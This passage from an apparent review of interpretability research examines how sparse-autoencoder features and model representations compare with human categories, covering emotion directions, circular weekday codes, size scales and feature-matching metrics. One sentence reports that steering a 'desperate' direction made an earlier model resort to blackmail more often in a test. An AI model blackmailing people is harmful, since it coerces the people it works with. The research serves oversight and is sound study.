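Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly distinguishes between the participants in a conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent 171 emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". They had a model write dialogues in which a user and an AI assistant each had a specified emotion. They then computed separate directions for the user's and the assistant's emotions during each participant's turns.

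The model had one set of directions for the present speaker and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker, rather than one set for the user and another for the assistant. For example, the direction for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turn was similar to the direction for the user's anger on the user's turn. The pattern was the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the user and the assistant.

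A safety team would more naturally ask how desperate the assistant is. This matters because strengthening the "desperate" direction made an earlier version of the model resort to blackmail substantially more often in a test. But on the user's turn, the present-speaker direction reflects the user's desperation, so the team has to switch directions each time the speaker changes. Chat software marks whose turn it is, so this translation is as simple as the one in Othello.

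The directions for the other speaker also seem to include how the current speaker might react, a combination English has no ordinary word for. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation, whether or not it affects what the character is saying. Their probe identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents on which it responded most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the test dialogues. The model may store moods in some nonlinear way or work them out when needed. If so, there is no direction for the assistant's mood that a dictionary could find, even though any reader would understand the concept.

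These emotion directions came from labelled text, so they are evidence about the model, not about SAEs. Dictionary learning can have an advantage here because researchers don't have to guess the model's categories in advance. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They began with probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used the features of a large dictionary to find the right quantities: the number of characters so far on the line, the line's width and the number of characters left.

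### Circles

Even when a dictionary finds the right quantity, it may split that quantity across several features. A single direction can't represent the days of the week well, because they form a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 arranges the days in order around a circle, and does the same with months and the years of the 20th century.

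Engels and colleagues count the circle as one two-dimensional feature rather than two ordinary features, even though two directions are enough to describe the plane it lies in. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if one can rotate and shift it so that it separates into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing how far east a point on it lies narrows down how far north it lies, and both coordinates are usually needed at once.

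The sparsity penalty makes an SAE use more than two features for a circle. Suppose the circle has radius one and is centred at the origin. Activations can't be negative, so an SAE could use four features pointing north, east, south and west. If Monday is due east and the days are evenly spaced, every day except Monday needs two of these features, and the average total activation is 1.27. With seven features, one for each day, every day needs only one feature, with an activation of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but the second is sparser.

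If a concept filled the whole circle, it would have no natural number of features. A point halfway between two neighbouring features needs both, with a total activation of 1.41 for four features evenly spaced around the circle, 1.04 for twelve and 1.01 for twenty-four. Each added feature reduces this total by less than the one before, so the number of features depends on how much room the dictionary has, not on the concept.

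Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping learned features that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They also showed that two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such circles. Moving the representation of the starting day in questions like "Two days from Monday is" changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at that layer.

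For weekdays, though, the seven pieces may be correct. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether a model uses the positions between two days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that the representation of "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday, suggesting that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B too, but they were at most 6 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by about a minute at most, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

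Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than round it from one day to the other. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers had removed the effect of the surrounding words. An SAE with a feature for each day would therefore match both the model's representation of the days and the calendar. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

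### What happens to a scale of size

Size is continuous, so it shows the problem better. Imagine a model that represents the length of an animal as a position on a curve running from wasps to whales. An SAE with room for five features might divide the curve like this:

| Learned feature | Range | Animals that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under 5 cm | Wasps, snails |
| B | 4–20 cm | Mice, sparrows, goldfish |
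| C | 15–60 cm | Hedgehogs, lobsters, rabbits, cats |
| D | 50 cm–2 m | Foxes, geese, labradors, sheep |
| E | Over 1.5 m | Horses, elephants, whales |

People might call A "tiny creatures" and E "large animals", but C has no everyday name. Someone labelling it from passages of text would mostly see cats and rabbits, and might write "pets". They would then wrongly expect the feature to fire on goldfish and not on lobsters. The category would also score low on Corter and Gluck's measure of usefulness, because cats and lobsters have almost nothing in common except their length. Even "medium-sized" is a poor match, because people usually judge an animal's size against others of its kind, so they can call a horse small even though it is longer than a cat they call large.

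Changing the level doesn't help. Splitting C gives even more arbitrary ranges, and merging it with D gives "15 cm to 2 m". Merging all five gives a feature that fires on every animal and doesn't indicate size, unless its strength happens to vary with length. The features do encode size, but a reader has to combine several of them to recover it. For example, an animal that activates C and D about equally is probably 50 or 60 cm long.

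Some learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the character count of a line in ways that people do not. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each fire over a range of positions in the line. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. At most positions two features are active, and together the ten reconstruct the model's representation of 150 counts quite accurately. The model itself represents the count on a single twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. Replacing the model's position on this curve with the position for another count changed where the model broke the line.

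Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of reassembling the pieces a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly avoids this work, but they found that it took researchers a lot of time and was hard to apply to concepts without an obvious number attached. Labels written by software aren't a dependable shortcut. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the work on openly available models, compares such position features with their automatic labels and documents ways the labels go wrong.

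### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this fragmentation more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a concept manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings.

In capture, the same small group of features is active at every point on the manifold, and their relative strengths give the position. No feature has a meaning of its own, but the group is easy to treat as one object. In tiling, each feature covers a region of the manifold. Tiling can be shattering, where the regions barely overlap, as with one feature per weekday, or dilution, where many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

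Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose structure they knew. They hid 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. SAEs with 512 features captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at once. The shapes shattered when the SAEs could use fewer features and became diluted when they could use more. This complicates any advice drawn from Peng and colleagues, whose small dictionaries kept their broad features better when they could use more features at once.

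They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each. They collected activations for concepts that vary along a scale, such as temperature, age, colour and formality. For each concept, they picked the most helpful features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Accuracy kept rising well after the features outnumbered the manifold's dimensions, so these SAEs were diluting the concepts. The published result averages over concepts and SAE types, so some concepts may have been diluted less than others.

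Some features group years in a way that people rarely do. Most of the SAEs had features for the last digit of the year as well as features for the decade. "The seventies" is an ordinary concept, but hardly anyone groups 1957, 1967 and 1977 together. The digits are useful for writing dates, so this grouping might come partly from the model and not only from the dictionary.

Individual features differed considerably between SAEs, but the arrangement of points on a given manifold was very similar across them. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features still cover much the same region of activation space. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why strengthening a single feature often steers a model badly. If a feature covers one patch of a curve, moving activations far in that feature's direction takes them off the curve.

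They propose treating groups of features as the unit of interpretation. To find the groups, they record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fit a formula from physics called the Ising model to these records:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after allowing for all the others. Features that capture a manifold together have positive links, while features that shatter one have negative links because they fire together less often than their frequencies would predict. In the size example, A and D would belong to the same group because no animal activates both.

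Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them clearly. Across a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

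A group like this could give an overseer a usable concept again, because "temperature" describes the whole group better than any label describes one piece of it. But the test covered only nine features, and the groups are harder to separate when a feature belongs to several manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround until someone builds dictionaries designed to find manifolds directly.

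### Variables or combinations?

In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a discussion by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that SAEs look for the wrong kind of thing. For example, a network might draw animals on request. Its first half would read the request and set fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half would draw whatever those variables describe.

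An SAE trained on the second half of the network would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might find "fat giraffe". But that half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the variables to describe a unicorn, that half would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

Bushnaq argues that good variables are useful because they combine freely. Temperature and volume, for example, can take any pair of values, and both always apply. An SAE is trained to use features that are rarely active, so it tends to return common combinations of values rather than the variables themselves. Bushnaq thinks human abstractions are mostly like the variables. If so, a dictionary full of recognisable features could still miss both how the model works and how people think.

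*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a later version, with a thousand animal features in a subspace of only fifty dimensions. If those dimensions are attributes like furriness, the same vector can be described as one animal or as fifty attribute values, and nothing in the vector favours either description. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which description to use, because it assumes an SAE that can use as many features at once as the model does, so it doesn't cover an SAE limited to 32 active features, which can't describe an animal by fifty attributes.

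The blogger nostalgebraist replied that language models do a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. The variables for drawing animals would be inactive while the model was translating Latin, so they would be sparse across the whole dataset. A dictionary also has to cover every task, and it needs fewer features to represent fifty attributes that fire together than to represent a thousand animals. On this view, the problem is worst when the dictionary is large and its data narrow, as with the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences about Mary and John.

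Sam Marks asked whether SAEs merely pick up patterns in the text that the model ignores. Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs on a small language model, then on a copy with random weights. The features from the random copy looked much worse. The best fired on a single word, and most had no obvious pattern. Good features therefore depend on something the model has learned. But this doesn't show that the model computes with them, since the trained drawing network would also yield a tidy "giraffe" feature.

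The unicorn example suggests a more direct test, which is to set a model's supposed variables to a combination that never occurs and see whether the later layers handle it sensibly. A network trained on Othello passes this test. As Nanda and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues edited the network's representation into positions that no legal game can reach, and it still predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network must therefore use something like a separate variable for each square rather than a list of familiar positions. The character count also supports Bushnaq's view, since the model compares one continuous quantity with another while the dictionary shows ten overlapping ranges. Weekdays are evidence against his view, because the model seems to make no use of positions between the days, and the individual days are the real units.

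The claim about human abstractions is weaker. "Size" and "temperature" are variables, but the categories that Rosch's students named first, such as "chair" and "bird", are combinations of attributes that usually occur together, like wings and feathers. Bushnaq expects an SAE to return just such combinations. A "giraffe" feature may therefore match a person's concept well even where it misdescribes the model's computation.

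People who oversee models need some concepts that are categories and others that are scales. A single learned feature may be enough to check whether a conversation is about poisons, which is a category. But a model's certainty about its answer lies on a scale, and if the dictionary has divided that scale into pieces, a feature for "fairly unsure" will miss the answers the model is least sure about.

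## How closely do models and their learned features match human categories?

Very different minds might arrive at the same concepts because they all deal with the same world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of an object have no effect on things far away from it. To predict whether a dog will run into the road, for example, you need to know roughly where it is and how fast it is moving, but not the position of every hair. A system with limited memory works best if it keeps such summaries and discards the rest, so people and AI models might keep similar ones.

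If this hypothesis is right, models with different designs and training data should form categories similar to one another's and to people's. Models' categories could instead match one another's but not people's, as would happen if every Othello network learned "mine" and "yours". The hypothesis also doesn't specify how fine-grained the categories should be, since "dog" and "labrador" could both be natural abstractions.

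Comparing models with people directly, without an SAE, helps to tell whether a mismatch comes from the model or from the dictionary.

### Broad categories and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people. Their human data came from Rosch's typicality studies of 1973 and 1975 and from *Natural categories*, the 1978 study in which students disagreed about bookends. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is. For example, people rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash.

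The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers also tested two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe. For each item, they recorded the vector a model looks up for the word before any processing, and the activation vectors in later layers when the word appeared in a short standard sentence. They then grouped the items with k-means, which divides points into k clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's average. They set k to the number of human categories.

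They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much better an item's cluster predicts its human category than a random clustering would. A score of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. The average was about 0.45 for the unprocessed vectors and 0.55 at each model's best layer. If all 34 categories were the same size and errors fell evenly across them, a score of 0.55 would mean roughly a quarter of the items were in the wrong cluster.

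Model size had little effect on agreement with human categories. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of recent models. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, most of the agreement appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Broad human categories therefore seem easy to learn from which words appear together. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it, because all these models learned from human text and could have picked up the categories from people's words rather than from any structure in the world.

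The test also can't show which level of category best fits a model's representations, because the researchers chose the number of clusters. Categories such as furniture, fruit and clothing are one level above the basic level. A model that divided furniture into chairs, tables and lamps exactly as people do would not score any higher for it.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how similar each one's vector was to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this order with people's typicality ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that chatbots use. The layers with the best category boundaries had weaker correlations than the unprocessed vectors.

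This shows that overall similarity doesn't track typicality, but the models might still encode typicality along a few directions that have little effect on overall similarity. A probe trained on the ratings would be a better test of whether they do.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by adding its complexity to its spread:

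L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its cluster's centre)

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For the earlier example of eight animals, it is 0 bits if they all form one cluster, 1 bit if they are split into dogs and birds, 2 bits if they are split into labradors, poodles, robins and sparrows, and 3 bits if every animal is alone. Finer groupings require more bits but reduce the spread, so the formula is another way to weigh broad categories against narrow ones.

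The models' clusters scored better (lower) than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep distinctions that are useful for flexible reasoning. But the formula uses distances between the models' own vectors, and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small. Human categories would therefore almost certainly score worse even if people compressed information just as aggressively in their own minds.

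### What models call things

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested the basic level more directly by asking two models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, to describe the main subject of a photograph "in minimal words". They used 28,250 photographs, 50 for each of 565 everyday categories such as "airplane" and "antelope", and counted a reply as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

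Llama used the basic-level name for 60% of the photographs and Molmo for 52%. Both used basic-level names somewhat more often for living things than for other objects. When Sawyer and colleagues prompted the models to name a relevant kind of expert, claim to be one and then describe the picture, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. They compare this drop with human experts' use of narrower names.

These rates are much lower than the 99% that Rosch and colleagues found when students named pictures freely, but the scoring makes the two hard to compare. A reply without the expected word might use a broader term, a narrower term, a synonym or a wrong name, and the researchers didn't separate these cases. Replies were also limited to 30 tokens, and with the expert prompt the models used some of those tokens to introduce themselves, which left less room for the description.

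Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model organises its categories internally. People mostly write "dog" under pictures of dogs, so a model trained on their captions will learn to write "dog" too. It could do this with a strong internal category for dogs, or with forty separate breed categories that each produce the word "dog". Sawyer and colleagues leave open how models represent these categories internally.

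### What counts as a match?

Before comparing features with human categories, one has to decide what a match is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both as sets. A human concept is the set of inputs to which people would apply it, and a learned feature is the set of inputs on which it fires. This fits the way researchers label features in practice. Zhang and colleagues then distinguish three degrees of match:

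- Detection: the feature fires on every case of the concept, whatever else it fires on.
- Separation: the feature fires on every case of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation: the feature's region of activation space fits the concept closely, even in places where there are no data.

An "animal" feature detects dogs but doesn't separate them from cats. A feature that separates dogs from everything else in the current data might still fire on an unfamiliar input that isn't a dog, because its region could include a large area with no data. Approximation is a stricter standard that penalises including this extra area.

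Real features rarely meet any of these standards exactly, so researchers need a measure of error. One option is to count the inputs that belong to the concept or the feature's set, but not both. The table applies this count to the earlier example of 200 passages about animals, 50 of which mention a dog, and compares it with the F1 score.

| What the learned feature fires on | Dogs missed | False alarms | Share of passages wrong | F1 for "dog" |
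|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labradors | 40 | 0 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Animals | 0 | 150 | 75% | 0.40 |
| Household pets | 20 | 45 | 32.5% | 0.48 |
| Dogs, except labradors | 10 | 0 | 5% | 0.89 |
| Nothing at all | 50 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

The labrador feature matches "dog" better than the pet feature when measured by the share of errors, but worse when measured by F1. So whether a narrow or a broad feature is closer to a human concept can depend on the measure. A feature that never fires makes fewer errors than the pet feature, because most of the passages aren't about dogs. This problem gets worse for rare concepts, which is a good reason to prefer F1.

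A group of features can match a concept even when no single feature does. One simple way to combine them is to require any of them to fire, which suits a concept like an animal when each feature covers one breed. Another is to require all of them to fire, as Zhang and colleagues do. For example, if one feature fires on animals longer than 15 cm and another on animals shorter than 60 cm, neither alone separates medium-sized animals from the rest, but the two fire together only on animals between 15 and 60 cm long.

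Zhang and colleagues prove when the second method can work for an SAE with ReLU activations, where each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. A group of such features can separate a concept if and only if no other input, or limit of other inputs, lies in the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's cases. "Extreme temperatures" fails this test because mild temperatures lie between the hot ones and the cold ones. Requiring either a "hot" feature or a "cold" feature to fire would work. The theorem shows only that suitable features could exist, and training might not find them.

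They also measured how often single features match a concept in practice, again using the first letters of words. They tested 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B on the roughly 169,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters. For each letter, they found the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it, and counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens that feature fired on began with the letter.

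Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter passed. Most often, the feature fired on nearly all the tokens that began with its letter, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as began with that letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and features in general tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues describe the SAEs' concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Choosing the feature with the best F1 score instead also gave a 5% pass rate. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the model represented the human concept well, but the SAEs had a slightly different one.

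An automatic label can make a near miss like this hard to notice. A language model's description of the "b" feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

The near misses also complicate the account of feature absorption as a narrow category taking over part of a broad one. In one SAE, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", and another feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", so neither feature's set of tokens contained the other's. Zhang and colleagues found the same for nearly all of the 7,067 absorbing features they examined. Unlike in the dog and labrador example, then, absorption with letters occurs between overlapping categories that people wouldn't have chosen.

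### Sets of active features

An SAE represents each word by a set of active features, and these sets might resemble human categories even if single features don't. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by repeating Shani and colleagues' tests. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", recorded which learned features were active on it, and compared words by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features active on both words divided by the number active on at least one.

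They then sorted the words into as many clusters as there were human categories, once by shared features and once by similarity of raw activations. The table gives the AMI at the best layer for each of the eight models they tested, or the range for models with several SAEs.

| Model | Raw activations | Sets of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
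| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Feature sets recovered human categories much better than chance, but usually slightly worse than the activations they came from. Only four of the 35 SAEs beat the raw activations. All four were from the larger Gemma models and used the variant that activates the most features, about 60 to 150 per token. This variant scored higher than the two sparser ones for every Gemma model and dictionary size. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues found in small dictionaries. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. In that variant, going from about 16,000 to 262,000 features raised the score for three of the Gemma models and lowered it for the other two.

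The feature sets matched human judgments of typicality no better than the raw activations did. Within most categories, the number of features an item shared with the category name was almost unrelated to how typical people thought the item was. It was more closely related to how similar the model's activations were for the item and the category name.

Bolik and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Shani and colleagues, but they found an AMI of about 0.1 for unprocessed word vectors, compared with 0.45 in the earlier study. They used a different clustering method and fewer models, and it isn't clear whether that explains the gap. The comparison between SAE features and raw activations is more reliable because both went through the same procedure.

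Jaccard similarity is also a demanding test for human concepts because it weights every active feature equally. Suppose "robin" and "penguin" each activate 40 features and share ten, one of which is a perfect "bird" feature. Their similarity is 10 ÷ 70, or 0.14, and the "bird" feature contributes no more to it than a feature for two-syllable words would. An auditor looking for the concept of a bird would need only that one feature. The result is therefore a reason for caution about treating the whole set of active features as a description of a word's meaning, but weaker evidence about whether useful single features exist.

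### Yellow shovels

If a set of features describes a word's meaning, adding a detail should mostly add features. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus others for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this by putting up to five adjectives, such as ones for colour, size and condition, in front of each of 200 nouns. They recorded which features were active on the noun itself, with and without adjectives, and measured what share of the original features switched off when they added adjectives.

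Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect. The share was also higher in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the features.

SAEs can pass this kind of test under ideal conditions. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial vectors made by adding known features together. When the SAEs were large enough, two features combined activated nearly the same set of latents as the two did separately. The losses must therefore come from something about real activations or how SAEs divide them.

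Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption, lost features at about the same rate as other kinds. This is evidence against absorption as the cause of the losses, though a "yellow shovel" feature could in principle keep the "shovel" feature from activating. Simulated interference between overlapping directions could produce losses of a similar size in some layers, but not the rise in later layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the model had at least represented that information before the point where the SAE missed it.

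Some of the losses may also be harmless. A feature that responds to a noun directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them, which might partly explain why the first adjective matters most. Lost features were only slightly harder for a language model to label than features that stayed on. In an SAE with a fixed number of active features, some losses are unavoidable because each new feature has to replace an old one.

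Bolik and colleagues caution that adjectives are only one way to change a phrase, and that other kinds of SAE might behave differently. They also didn't check whether the features that switched off were the ones people would most associate with the noun. For a monitor, it matters a lot whether "yellow shovel" loses the "shovel" feature itself or thirty obscure ones.

### Birds and everyday scenes

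Images make it easier to check whether a concept has a matching feature, because people have already annotated large collections of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses two such collections. One contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. The other, COCO, contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object, such as giraffes, umbrellas and cars. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

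They allowed several features to match one human concept, using a procedure that works as follows:

1. Find the feature that best fits the concept, with more weight on precision than on recall.
2. Set aside the cases that this feature covers, and find the feature that best fits the rest.
3. Count the group as active whenever any of its features fires.
4. Stop when another feature no longer raises the group's F1 score, or when the group has three features.

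Suppose the concept is "dog", there are 50 dogs, and the dictionary has features for 20 terriers, 15 poodles and 10 labradors. The best single feature, terriers, has an F1 score of 0.57. The three together cover 45 of the 50 dogs with no false alarms and score 0.95. Emphasizing precision in the first step keeps the procedure from choosing "animal", which would cover every dog but could not be narrowed by adding more features.

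A bigger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. This was necessary because, on the bird photographs, two existing measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and a third gave a higher score to the untrained SAE.

A feature can still match a concept well by coincidence. One feature matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to tennis scenes, whether or not a ball was visible. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image generator to make nearly 5,500 pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. They either changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed an object from an everyday scene.

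The perturbation score measures whether the matched features respond correctly to an edit. For each pair, a group of features scores +1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The score is the average for the attribute that was added minus the average for the one that was removed. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" features switch on 50 times and off 5 times, and the "plain" features switch off 40 times and on 10 times. The averages are 0.45 and −0.30, so the score is 0.75, out of a possible 2. The edits to everyday scenes only remove objects, so the maximum there is 1.

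The next table shows how both scores changed with dictionary size for CLIP. The four types of SAE differ mainly in how they limit feature activity. TopK allows a fixed number of active features per image, BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch of images, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains small and large dictionaries together.

| Type of SAE | Match, birds | Perturbation score, birds | Match, scenes | Perturbation score, scenes |
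|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 features | Similar to match | Levels off at about 512–1,024 | Falls above about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar to match | Levels off or keeps rising slowly | Best at 2,048, but lower than other types |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Levels off at about 512–1,024 | Falls above about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Levels off at about 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

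Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best. Larger dictionaries often had features that matched human annotations better but responded less reliably when the annotated concept itself changed. This is clearest in the TopK results on birds, where the match kept improving long after the perturbation score had begun to fall. Choosing a dictionary by its match alone would have meant picking one of the least trustworthy.

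However, the conclusion depends on the vision model. With DINOv2, the declines were smaller, and the perturbation score of Matryoshka SAEs on birds kept improving up to the largest sizes. On the bird photographs, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also reconstructed new images less accurately, which suggests too little training data. Part of the decline may therefore come from overfitting rather than from features becoming too narrow. All these dictionaries are far smaller than the ones for language models, so the "moderate" sizes here can't be used to recommend a size for language models.

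The edited images aren't perfect either. In a blind recheck, the researchers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed automatic screening. Features matched to attributes that an edit was not supposed to change also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

For every type of SAE, groups of features matched the annotations much less closely than linear probes trained on the same annotations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. A linear classifier had an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combination of SAE features scored 0.897 with a fixed budget of active features and 0.752 with an L1 penalty. They note that the comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which had more help from the labels. They also scored the classifier on its own training data. Still, both results suggest that much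 of the mismatch comes from the dictionary, since a simple classifier can recover the human concepts from the vision models' activations.

### Are basic-level categories easier to match?

Features matched the objects in everyday scenes noticeably better than the attributes of birds. People use words like "giraffe", "umbrella" and "car" without thinking, while "has orange upperparts" is closer to something a birdwatcher would write down. We would expect this if SAEs, like people, did best at the basic level of categorization.

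But the two sets of concepts differ in other ways too. Klotz and colleagues attribute the better match for objects to the categories being fewer and easier to tell apart. The bird annotations contain mistakes, and some attributes are very rare. None of the four images that most strongly activated the features for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers also trained separate SAEs on the two collections, so the dictionaries were different.

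The way of combining features may have further disadvantaged bird attributes, most of which pair a body part with a colour or pattern. Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE might represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Their procedure counts a group as active when any of its features fires, so this pair would respond to every striped bird and every visible belly. Requiring both to fire, as Zhang and colleagues do, would work better. The features matched to "orange upperparts" did respond to orange birds, including ones whose orange feathers were underneath.

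More fundamentally, a striped breast is an attribute, of the sort that Rosch's students listed when they described a category, whereas "robin" is a narrower category than "bird". A proper test would compare "animal", "bird" and "robin" on the same images with the same dictionary, and check that each level had similar numbers of examples. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, would be a natural source because its labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. The test would show whether the level with the best F1 score is the one that people name first, and whether that level changes as the dictionary grows. None of the experiments by Klotz, Bolik or Zhang and their colleagues makes this comparison.

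Zhang and colleagues tested SAEs on nested human categories, though not on basic-level ones. Most of their 1,614 category pairs were based on spelling, such as words beginning with "st" within words beginning with "s". Others used lists of words, such as weekdays within "time". The features for the two categories were nested in the same way in fewer than 1% of pairs, and often one feature represented both categories. A list such as weekdays usually had its own feature, but in 60% of cases neither that feature nor the one for the broader category contained the other. With random sets of words of the same size, this happened in only 13% of cases.

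Starting from the features gave a better result. The test used 40 pairs in which one feature's set lay inside that of another fairly specific feature. A language model rated 70% of them as a sensible match of a narrow category with a broader one, such as Reuters and CNN inside "news media". Such pairs were uncommon, though. Of the features that lay inside another, 87% lay inside a very broad one, and only 3% of those pairs were rated sensible. An auditor who browses the dictionary may therefore find small hierarchies that are easy to understand, but will rarely find one they had in mind beforehand.

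## Can a dictionary hold broad and narrow concepts at once?

Someone skimming a model for anything suspicious needs broader features than a fraud specialist does. A dictionary with features at several levels of breadth could serve both, especially if it showed which narrow features belong under which broad ones. Peng and colleagues found both broad and narrow features in very large dictionaries, although the broad ones could have gaps. Other researchers have redesigned the SAE to keep broad features intact, and some designs also record how broad and narrow features are related.

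### How activations could encode a hierarchy

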